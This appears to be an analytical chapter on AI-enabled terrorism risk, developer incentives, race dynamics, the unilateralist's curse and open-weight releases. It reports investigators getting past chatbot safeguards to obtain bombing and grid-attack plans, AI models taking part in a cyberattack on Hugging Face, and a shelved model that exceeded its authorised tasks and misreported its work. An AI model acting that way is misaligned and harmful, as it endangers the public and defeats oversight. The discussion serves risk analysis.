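Most uplift studies use models with weakened safeguards, so they measure how much a model could help someone who got past those safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) instead got attack plans from four public chatbots. According to GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence*, in spring 2026 two of the chatbots gave information for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours.

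All four companies' safeguards at some point refused a request, removed material or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. A refusal rate from a single round of questions would not have shown this, because a determined user keeps trying.

GAO says the chatbots assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months, so the uplift it describes is mainly a saving of time. The size of that saving is an estimate, because GAO does not report a comparison team that did the same work with a search engine. The investigators were also professionals, and GAO notes that results could vary with the user's experience.

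GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. To carry out a plan that passes such a check, someone still has to get the materials, make them work, avoid the police and go through with it. A plan may also look sound on paper but fail when someone tries it, as Boko Haram's motorcyclists found. Saving time on planning matters most where planning was the obstacle. It seldom was for shootings and simple bombings, though shorter preparation does give friends and police less time to notice.

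### From uplift to greater risk

The argument that AI raises the danger of catastrophic terrorism holds only if AI helps attackers, that help extends to the hardest step, someone willing to carry out such an attack uses it, and defences do not keep pace.

Zhang and colleagues give good evidence that AI helps people solve problems on a computer. The best objection is that Hong and colleagues measured physical results and found that no more novices finished with AI than without it. Their data are consistent with a moderate effect, but make it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than tripled novices' success on a typical laboratory task.

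The claim about the hardest step is the weakest part of the argument for biology. AI saves the most time on reading and planning, while Aum Shinrikyo failed at obtaining and handling a dangerous organism. Participants in the laboratory trial did not even have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. Jia and colleagues reply that people overstate the difficulty of the practical work. They also showed, according to Chan and colleagues, that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but the 2025 trial shows that it can be far from enough.

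The objection is much weaker for cyber attacks, because they need no laboratory and a model can carry out the hard step itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability because, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Willingness is harder to study because researchers can't recruit real attackers. Hong and colleagues paid their participants, but 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. An attacker would have to persist for longer, in secret and without pay. Most people who want to kill choose an easier method. But a fanatic may be more persistent than a paid student, and Bostrom's point about large numbers applies to any tool with millions of users.

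The same models also help defenders design vaccines, repair software and look for suspicious accounts, and Anthropic's crop exercise was a defensive task. Some of these defences are slow, however. A company can block a dangerous request within seconds, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, and GAO's results show that determined users still get past the blocks. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90 per cent of their AI users gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, though this is weaker evidence than if those users had said they had no difficulty.

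### What would count as confirmation

The claim that AI will make terrorism worse is hard to test, because its supporters could count almost any attack as proof. Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and colleagues tried to be more exact in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may happen.

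Predictions about how an attack will unfold can be checked only after one has happened. Years without an attack would be evidence against the danger being urgent, but would not show that these predictions were wrong.

Even after an attack, a chatbot's name in the attacker's search history would prove only that the attacker had used it. To show that it helped, investigators would need the conversations and some sign that the answers solved a problem the attacker had been stuck on. They would also have to ask whether the attacker could have solved it with a search engine or a friend's help. The evidence that AI made a difference would be much stronger if an attacker with no relevant training succeeded at a task that had defeated trained groups than if a specialist worked a little faster.

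Laboratory trials could give an earlier warning. If a repeat of the 2025 trial found that many more people finished with AI than without it, the main objection to the argument for biology would be much weaker. A trial with experts would test how much AI adds to what they can already do. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, though it expects them to be substantially harder to run. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because a trial takes months and the model it tests may already be in public use.

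## What private developers gain and who bears the risk

Private firms now develop most of the world's advanced AI, and they would have to spend the money and time that safeguards against misuse require. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's research institute HAI, counts 95 notable AI models for 2025. Companies made 87, universities made one, and the two together made five. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, so it is not a full census and would probably miss a model that a government kept secret.

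Companies also own most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining owners, who may include governments. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

States still help pay for AI development. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. But Chinese government funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in the country's AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz, a business news site.

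Nuclear technology started under much tighter state control. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. Companies did much of the work as contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all fissile material in the country, and Congress did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

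Nuclear development was unsafe even under state control. Governments tested bombs in the open air and exposed soldiers and nearby residents to fallout. But an AI company loses sales when it decides to wait, a commercial pressure that the officials in charge of nuclear programs did not face.

### Externalities

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, such as illness from a factory's smoke. A clear case involving AI occurred in 2026, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, played a part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face suffered the break-in even though it was OpenAI that stood to profit from the models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it happened.

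An externality can distort a firm's decision to release a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the release earns the firm 100 but has a 1 per cent chance of causing 50,000 in harm, of which the firm would pay at most 1,000.

| | The firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost of harm | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 1% × 50,000 = 500 |
| Expected result | +90 | −400 |

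A firm that considers only its own gains and losses will release the model and spend too little on precautions. A safeguard that halved the chance of harm would save society an expected 250 but the firm only 5. If the safeguard cost 50, the firm would lose money by installing it, even though society would gain 200 overall.

The example leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. If a model helped doctors find treatments worth more than 400, its release would benefit society on balance. A firm that could not charge for those benefits might even release too few models. The example therefore shows only that a release can be profitable whether or not it is good for everyone else, not that firms should release fewer models.

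### When damages exceed what a firm owns

Courts can correct an externality by making whoever causes harm pay for it. If the firm in the example had to pay the full 50,000, its expected cost would be 500 and it would withhold the model. But a court cannot collect more than the firm owns, and limited liability means its shareholders lose at most what they invested. Economists call a firm that cannot pay the full damages "judgement-proof", because damages beyond its assets do not affect its decisions.

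A richer firm has more reason to be careful. The firm in the example would be indifferent to releasing the model if it had assets of 10,000. With assets of 20,000, it would face an expected cost of 200 and would not release it. Liability therefore deters start-ups and companies close to bankruptcy least, because they have little to lose.

The largest AI companies could pay for most accidents. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But the COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy trillions of dollars, and no AI company could compensate the victims of a similar disaster. A company's shares would also collapse in value once investors learned that it had caused such a disaster, so it would be least able to pay when the claims arrived.

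Victims of a terrorist who had used a chatbot would also have to prove that the chatbot made a difference, which is hard because uplift is difficult to measure.

Compulsory insurance could partly make up for a firm's missing assets. An insurer would charge for the risk in advance and could refuse to cover a firm that took too few precautions. But insurers have limited capital as well, and they need a record of past losses to set a price. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only about $60 million. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million and promised public money for most of that sum. The law helped create a private nuclear industry by moving much of the risk from the companies to the public.

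### A model of a technology race

Externalities can make a firm careless even if it has no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines what competition adds, using a mathematical model in which several teams each want to be first to build a very powerful AI.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
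2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

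Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams choose 0.2. An extra competitor makes each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by reducing safety.

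How much risk a team takes depends partly on what it knows about its rivals. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it is unlikely to win by skill. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it can take only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows. If it took more, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

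With *μ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. The other patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat many competitors than one.

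These percentages show the direction of each factor's effect, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real companies. The result about knowledge is awkward for policy, because governments and researchers usually want AI companies to disclose more about what their models can do. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

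In this model, a disaster is also the worst outcome for the team that causes it. Competition can therefore make teams reckless even when they share in the harm, and outsiders suffer losses as well.

### The assumptions behind the race

The result depends mainly on assuming that finishing first is worth much more than finishing second and that precautions slow a team down. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site, the model can apply to any technology that meets these conditions.

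AI has met these conditions only in part. Several companies sell competing models, and when one releases a better model, a rival can release its own a few months later. So far no company has gained a decisive lead, though one might if it built an AI that improved itself so quickly that its competitors never caught up. Precautions also do not always slow a company down. An AI agent that follows its instructions reliably is both safer and a better product.

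Other simplifications make the race look safer than it might be. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company in fifth place could also have an accident or release a dangerous model. They also assume that teams know how much risk they are taking. A company that overestimates its own safeguards would take more risk than it intended, and METR's and GAO's tests suggest that this can happen.

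### Why caution can pay

The model includes no customers, insurers, journalists or regulators, and no employees who might resign from its teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argues that such people can reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect at times among customers and in the media. He accepts that commercial competition can also drive a race to the bottom, and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it.

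Amodei has first-hand knowledge of this, but he also runs a company that benefits from a reputation for safety, and he offers no figures. He acknowledges that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead has the drawback of speeding up the whole field.

These pressures also protect a developer's customers better than they protect other people. A bank will not buy a model that deletes its files, so the developer has a strong reason to fix that fault. The bank has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. Concern for its reputation can push the developer to address such dangers, but only when outsiders find out about them.

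Fear of regulation has a similar weakness. A serious accident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them, so the careless company would bear only part of the burden and its competitors would bear the rest, which is another externality. This may help explain why developers ask governments for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei's essay proposes legislation, and OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In the race model, too, teams that would each cut precautions on their own can do better by agreeing not to.

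### OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks. It added monitoring of its AI agents and isolated its test systems more thoroughly. The release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, slipped by some weeks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work days after Anthropic had insisted it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

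OpenAI paused while its closest rival carried on, which a company concerned only with winning the race would not have done. It acted after its models had harmed another company, and another such attack just before a share sale would have been very damaging. Its behaviour fits the argument that reputation matters, but it also suggests that the pressure is strongest after something has gone wrong.

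In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done.

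This is better evidence that companies can be cautious, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before it had harmed any customer. But OpenAI had good commercial reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its work, since both faults would have harmed its customers. It had also released GPT-6 Astra the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. The decision does not show what the company would do with a model that pleased its customers and endangered only other people.

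### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

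The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay will have a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's commitments. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop better ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that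 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would do more, but 60 days would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

All these figures come from one model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are uncertain. They also measure only time. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to protect its model's weights against theft, and better protection could keep the model away from criminals and terrorists even if it arrived just two days later. A delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives could also lose the company customers if a competitor released a new model first.

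Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it was announced. Some of the rise may have been a recovery, because the price had fallen below its initial level the week before (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). One day of trading cannot show that investors reward caution, but it suggests that they do not always punish it. The company had also already completed its share sale, so announcing a delay did not put that money at risk.

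### Employees' doubts about the strongest models

Employees are well placed to judge unreleased models because they can see test results that customers and journalists cannot. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

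Mills does not name these people, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, their accounts weaken the argument that staff keep companies cautious. Employees can object, as OpenAI's researchers did over GPT-6.1 Astra, but many evidently doubt that their objections will always succeed. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

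Some employees and outside researchers have discussed keeping the most capable models inside the companies, which would stop violent groups from subscribing to them. A company could still profit by using such a model for its own research or by selling products based on it, so it would give up less than if it stopped training. But the model could still cause accidents, and thieves could still try to steal it. An unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Customers and the press would also know less about a model they could not use, so they would be less able to reward caution.

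## When one developer's release decides for everyone

A company that withholds a dangerous model, or a laboratory that withholds a hazardous method, protects the public only until someone else publishes an equivalent. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them in effect decides for the rest.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning actors can take an action alone, the action tends to happen too often. Each actor judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Some judge it too favourably and others too harshly, but only the favourable errors lead to action.

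One example is the grazier Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He reportedly expected that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have brought in rabbits but had not, and their restraint made no difference once he did. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the technology race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, teams cut precautions because they want to beat one another. The unilateralist's curse requires neither rivalry nor bad motives. Actors who cared only about the common good would still release too much if each relied on its own judgement. Ending competition between AI firms would therefore not remove the curse if each firm could still publish alone.

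### The arithmetic of independent judgement

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, *n* actors could make it, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their judgements are independent, the formula that gave the chance of at least one willing attacker also gives the chance that at least one of these actors goes ahead:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudgement, five actors produce a harmful release about 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵) and twenty actors about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Adding actors raises the risk even if each is equally careful, because there are more chances for someone to be wrong.

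In practice, judgements are seldom independent. AI developers read the same research and use many of the same tests, so if one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. The table compares three cases, all with a 10 per cent chance of misjudgement. The middle case uses invented numbers and assumes that a common source, such as a shared test, determines every actor's judgement half the time, and that the actors judge independently the other half.

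| Actors able to release | Independent judgements | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes it less likely that anyone goes ahead by mistake. But when that judgement is wrong, nobody objects, and asking colleagues for a second opinion will not reveal the error.

The probability *p* also depends on how harmful the action is. Bostrom and colleagues treat each actor's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and a typical error is also about 1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. If the true value is −3, that chance is less than 3 per cent even with twenty actors. The curse therefore matters most when the harm is small compared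 with the actors' uncertainty about it. This is reassuring for obvious catastrophes, but less so for new technology, where even experts may misjudge a severe danger.

### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published an account of how the scientists David Evans and Ryan Noyce had built a live horsepox virus from manufactured DNA at the University of Alberta in Canada. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American biotechnology company, funded the work. The DNA cost about $100,000.

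Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. Critics feared that the horsepox method would help someone recreate it without access to either laboratory.

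In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) explain that they wanted to test horsepox as a safer vaccine because early smallpox vaccines may have come from horses. Making the virus from DNA also gave them commercial freedom to use it. They expected the technique to help researchers design viruses that attack cancer as well. In their view, the paper describing this work revealed little, because talented scientists could already work from earlier publications and other people would lack the training and facilities. They obtained a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper.

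In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, the political scientist Gregory Koblentz (2018) found the case for the vaccine weak. He pointed out that newer vaccines already avoided the heart problems that Tonix cited. The US government, whose money the project would have needed, had said it did not want to fund a new type of smallpox vaccine. Koblentz also found a gap in oversight. American rules on dual-use research covered institutions that received federal money for life sciences, and Tonix had received none when it commissioned the work.

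Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, objected particularly to publication. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), he argues that the scientists could have studied the vaccine without publishing how they made the virus. They may not have needed to make it, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain.

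Specialists disagree about how much the paper would help an attacker. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concludes that it would help highly experienced people. They would still need time and money for further work, because horsepox is more similar to the virus for which scientists first developed the tools than it is to smallpox. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* says that many molecular biologists could carry out the method. The dispute matters because, as Bostrom points out, wider access makes it more likely that at least one person with access is willing to attack.

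The paper's route to publication fits the unilateralist's curse well. ScienceAlert reports that two journals rejected it before PLOS ONE accepted it. Scientists and public health experts had written to the publisher advising against publication. Inglesby observes that a paper needs only one journal to publish it, however many turn it down. If each journal independently had a one-in-three chance of accepting a paper, at least one of three would accept it about 70 per cent of the time.

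The motives fit less well, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, whereas Tonix hoped to make money from the vaccine. Evans and Noyce also did not rely entirely on their own judgement, since the agencies and a committee at PLOS ONE examined the paper. But the two researchers had asked for the agencies' opinions voluntarily, and these reviews came after the experiment. Noyce and Evans write that they told the WHO about their research interests, while Inglesby says that its smallpox research committee, of which Evans was a member, did not hear of the work until it was complete.

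It is also uncertain whether publication was a mistake. No one is known to have used the paper to make smallpox, and the dispute prompted American officials and DNA suppliers to consider stronger checks on orders. The case is good evidence that the most permissive decision prevails, though it does less to show that publishing was wrong.

Public criticism also had a drawback. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argues that media coverage spelled out the implications of the work and so spread the dangerous information more efficiently. But hardly anyone seemed to notice when Tonix later announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, according to Koblentz in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*.

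### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing a scientific method, because the developer cannot recall the copies. If the developer later discovers that the model is dangerous, it cannot repair the safeguards on those copies.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight releases from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code so that others can reproduce the model. The data and code help researchers, but someone who only wants to run a model or train it further can do so with the weights.

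Developers sometimes leave hazardous material out of a model's training data to limit misuse. The makers of Evo 2, an open model that analyses and generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the model on data from such viruses. The restored ability was modest, but the study shows that users can partly reverse this kind of safeguard.

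Developers of biological AI tools also seem not to restrict access according to how dangerous a tool is. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues examined 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5 per cent of those it rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. This is what one would expect if each team decided alone, though it could also mean that the teams had not considered misuse.

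The number of actors matters most for the first open release at a given level of capability. Once a model is available, another equally capable one adds little to what an attacker can do, so its developer can truthfully argue that releasing it changes almost nothing. That argument fails for the first developer, and it is weak when a later model is cheaper to run or better at one dangerous task.

### How capability spreads beyond the leaders

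The researchers Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects of more efficient AI development. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of capability. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level on the same budget, so the richest developers also move ahead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $100 million to develop and that the cost halves every year. Three years later, a developer with $12.5 million can reach it. But a leader still spending $100 million can then build a model that would have cost $800 million at the start, so the smaller developer remains behind even though it has reached the leader's earlier position.

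Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes a similar pattern in the market, where costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. For security, this means that only a few firms usually have a new dangerous capability at first, and their number, the *n* in the formula, then grows. The leaders' warning gives defenders some time to prepare, roughly as long as the lag between closed and open models.

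Estimates of the lag depend on what they compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the lag from the first day a public closed model matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

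Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses the length of tasks that models can complete, puts the gap at about 4.4 months.

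These figures may understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, compared with four to six months on public ones. Public comparisons also leave out the models that leading companies have not released.

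A general score also doesn't reliably indicate any particular danger. An open model could lag the best closed models by six months overall, but by much more or less in biology or hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. In such a case, defenders may have days to respond, even if the best closed models are months ahead.

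### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before release to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent (The Next Web, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The company's previous model had scored 33 per cent.

Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a worse score in a market where developers compete on scores. But it gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because hacking relies on general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without making the product much less useful. Users with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in, as researchers did with Evo 2. The removal may still stop people who lack the skill or the computers to retrain so large a model.

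Moonshot's decision also shows that developers have more choices than releasing everything or nothing. They can publish a weakened version, publish later, or give some users access before others. The model of the curse leaves out these ways of reducing harm because each actor in it either goes ahead or holds back.

### Deferring to others

An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it without consulting anyone. The actor can reason that if no one else wants to go ahead, their own estimate of the benefit is probably too high. In one version of the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, one of two actors should proceed only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54, where 1 is the typical size of an error. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, likewise argues that people are wrong to think the curse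 affects all actors however they reason.

This remedy requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are and to expect them to be equally careful. AI developers cannot easily judge either, especially when some work in secret.

A majority vote requires less calculation. If five actors each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful release, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will be wrong, but less than a 1 per cent chance that at least three, enough for a majority, will be. This improvement disappears if they all rely on the same faulty test, because the majority then makes the same mistake.

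Deciding who should vote is harder. Limiting the vote to those able to act would leave decisions about AI to a few companies with money at stake. It would also exclude anyone who never developed the technology because they thought it too dangerous, which would tilt the result towards release. A wider vote could include the people a release would affect, but they may not understand the technical risk, and explaining it to them could mean revealing dangerous details.

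Scientists have sometimes agreed to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists adopted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. It held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed on safety guidelines. The researchers belonged to a fairly small profession whose members could identify one another. AI developers, by contrast, work in rival countries under different laws. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national law can move the problem from individuals to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

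### Outside review and staged release

A reviewer with no stake in a project can catch errors that its authors miss. Inglesby wants the riskiest biological experiments reviewed before they start or receive funding, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, many people have already read it. He also wants the reasons for review decisions to be made public, so that other reviewers can learn from them.

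Review at the publication stage has not settled past disputes. After the bird flu experiments of 2011, a US government advisory board recommended that journals not publish the papers. Moratoriums and international meetings followed. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says the arguments for and against publication remain largely unresolved. It adds that a loud public fight over whether to suppress a result can reveal to attackers which methods experts fear most.

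Staged release means widening access in steps and checking for harm before each one. An AI developer might first let security researchers use a model, then sell access through its own servers, and publish the weights last. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the largest version nine months after the smallest. Two researchers at Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model before OpenAI released its own, which shows how one actor can end a delay for everyone.

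Staged release works best when defenders can use the delay, which is easier for software companies than for vaccine developers. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service twelve days before it published the weights. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious fault but probably too short to discover how determined criminals would misuse the model.

### When caution does harm

Vetoes produce the same problem in reverse. If a project needs everyone's consent, the person who most overestimates its harm can stop it, and the chance of a mistaken veto rises with the number of people who must agree. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A member may veto a resolution because it sincerely misjudges the common good or because it wants to protect an ally. An AI company with a seat on a review panel would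 have a commercial reason to find a rival's free model dangerous.

Withholding information can also delay the discovery that a danger is smaller than it seemed. In 2013 researchers described what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They kept its genetic sequence out of public databases to deny it to attackers. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the secrecy limited how many groups could assess the toxin or work on treatments. They recommend releasing information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers, which may mean sharing it with people only after checking their identity.

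Some people who defied their peers were right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in the Vietnam War. Most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a vote which included the public might have supported him, and that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. They also accept that excessive deference to authority may have prevented so many useful actions in the past that the curse did some good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that the curse does more good than harm.

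The Ellsberg case is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, but it is less persuasive about weapons technology. An unwise leak may embarrass a government or endanger particular people, whereas a published method for making a contagious disease could kill millions. The argument for deferring to others is strongest when the possible harm is extreme and irreversible.

### The case for open models

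Open models bring benefits that a company selling access may not provide. Mozilla describes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and a model that lets East African farmers diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. On one index in September 2026, the best open model scored three points below the best closed one and cost 60 per cent as much. Users can also keep private data on their own computers and continue to use a model after its developer shuts down.

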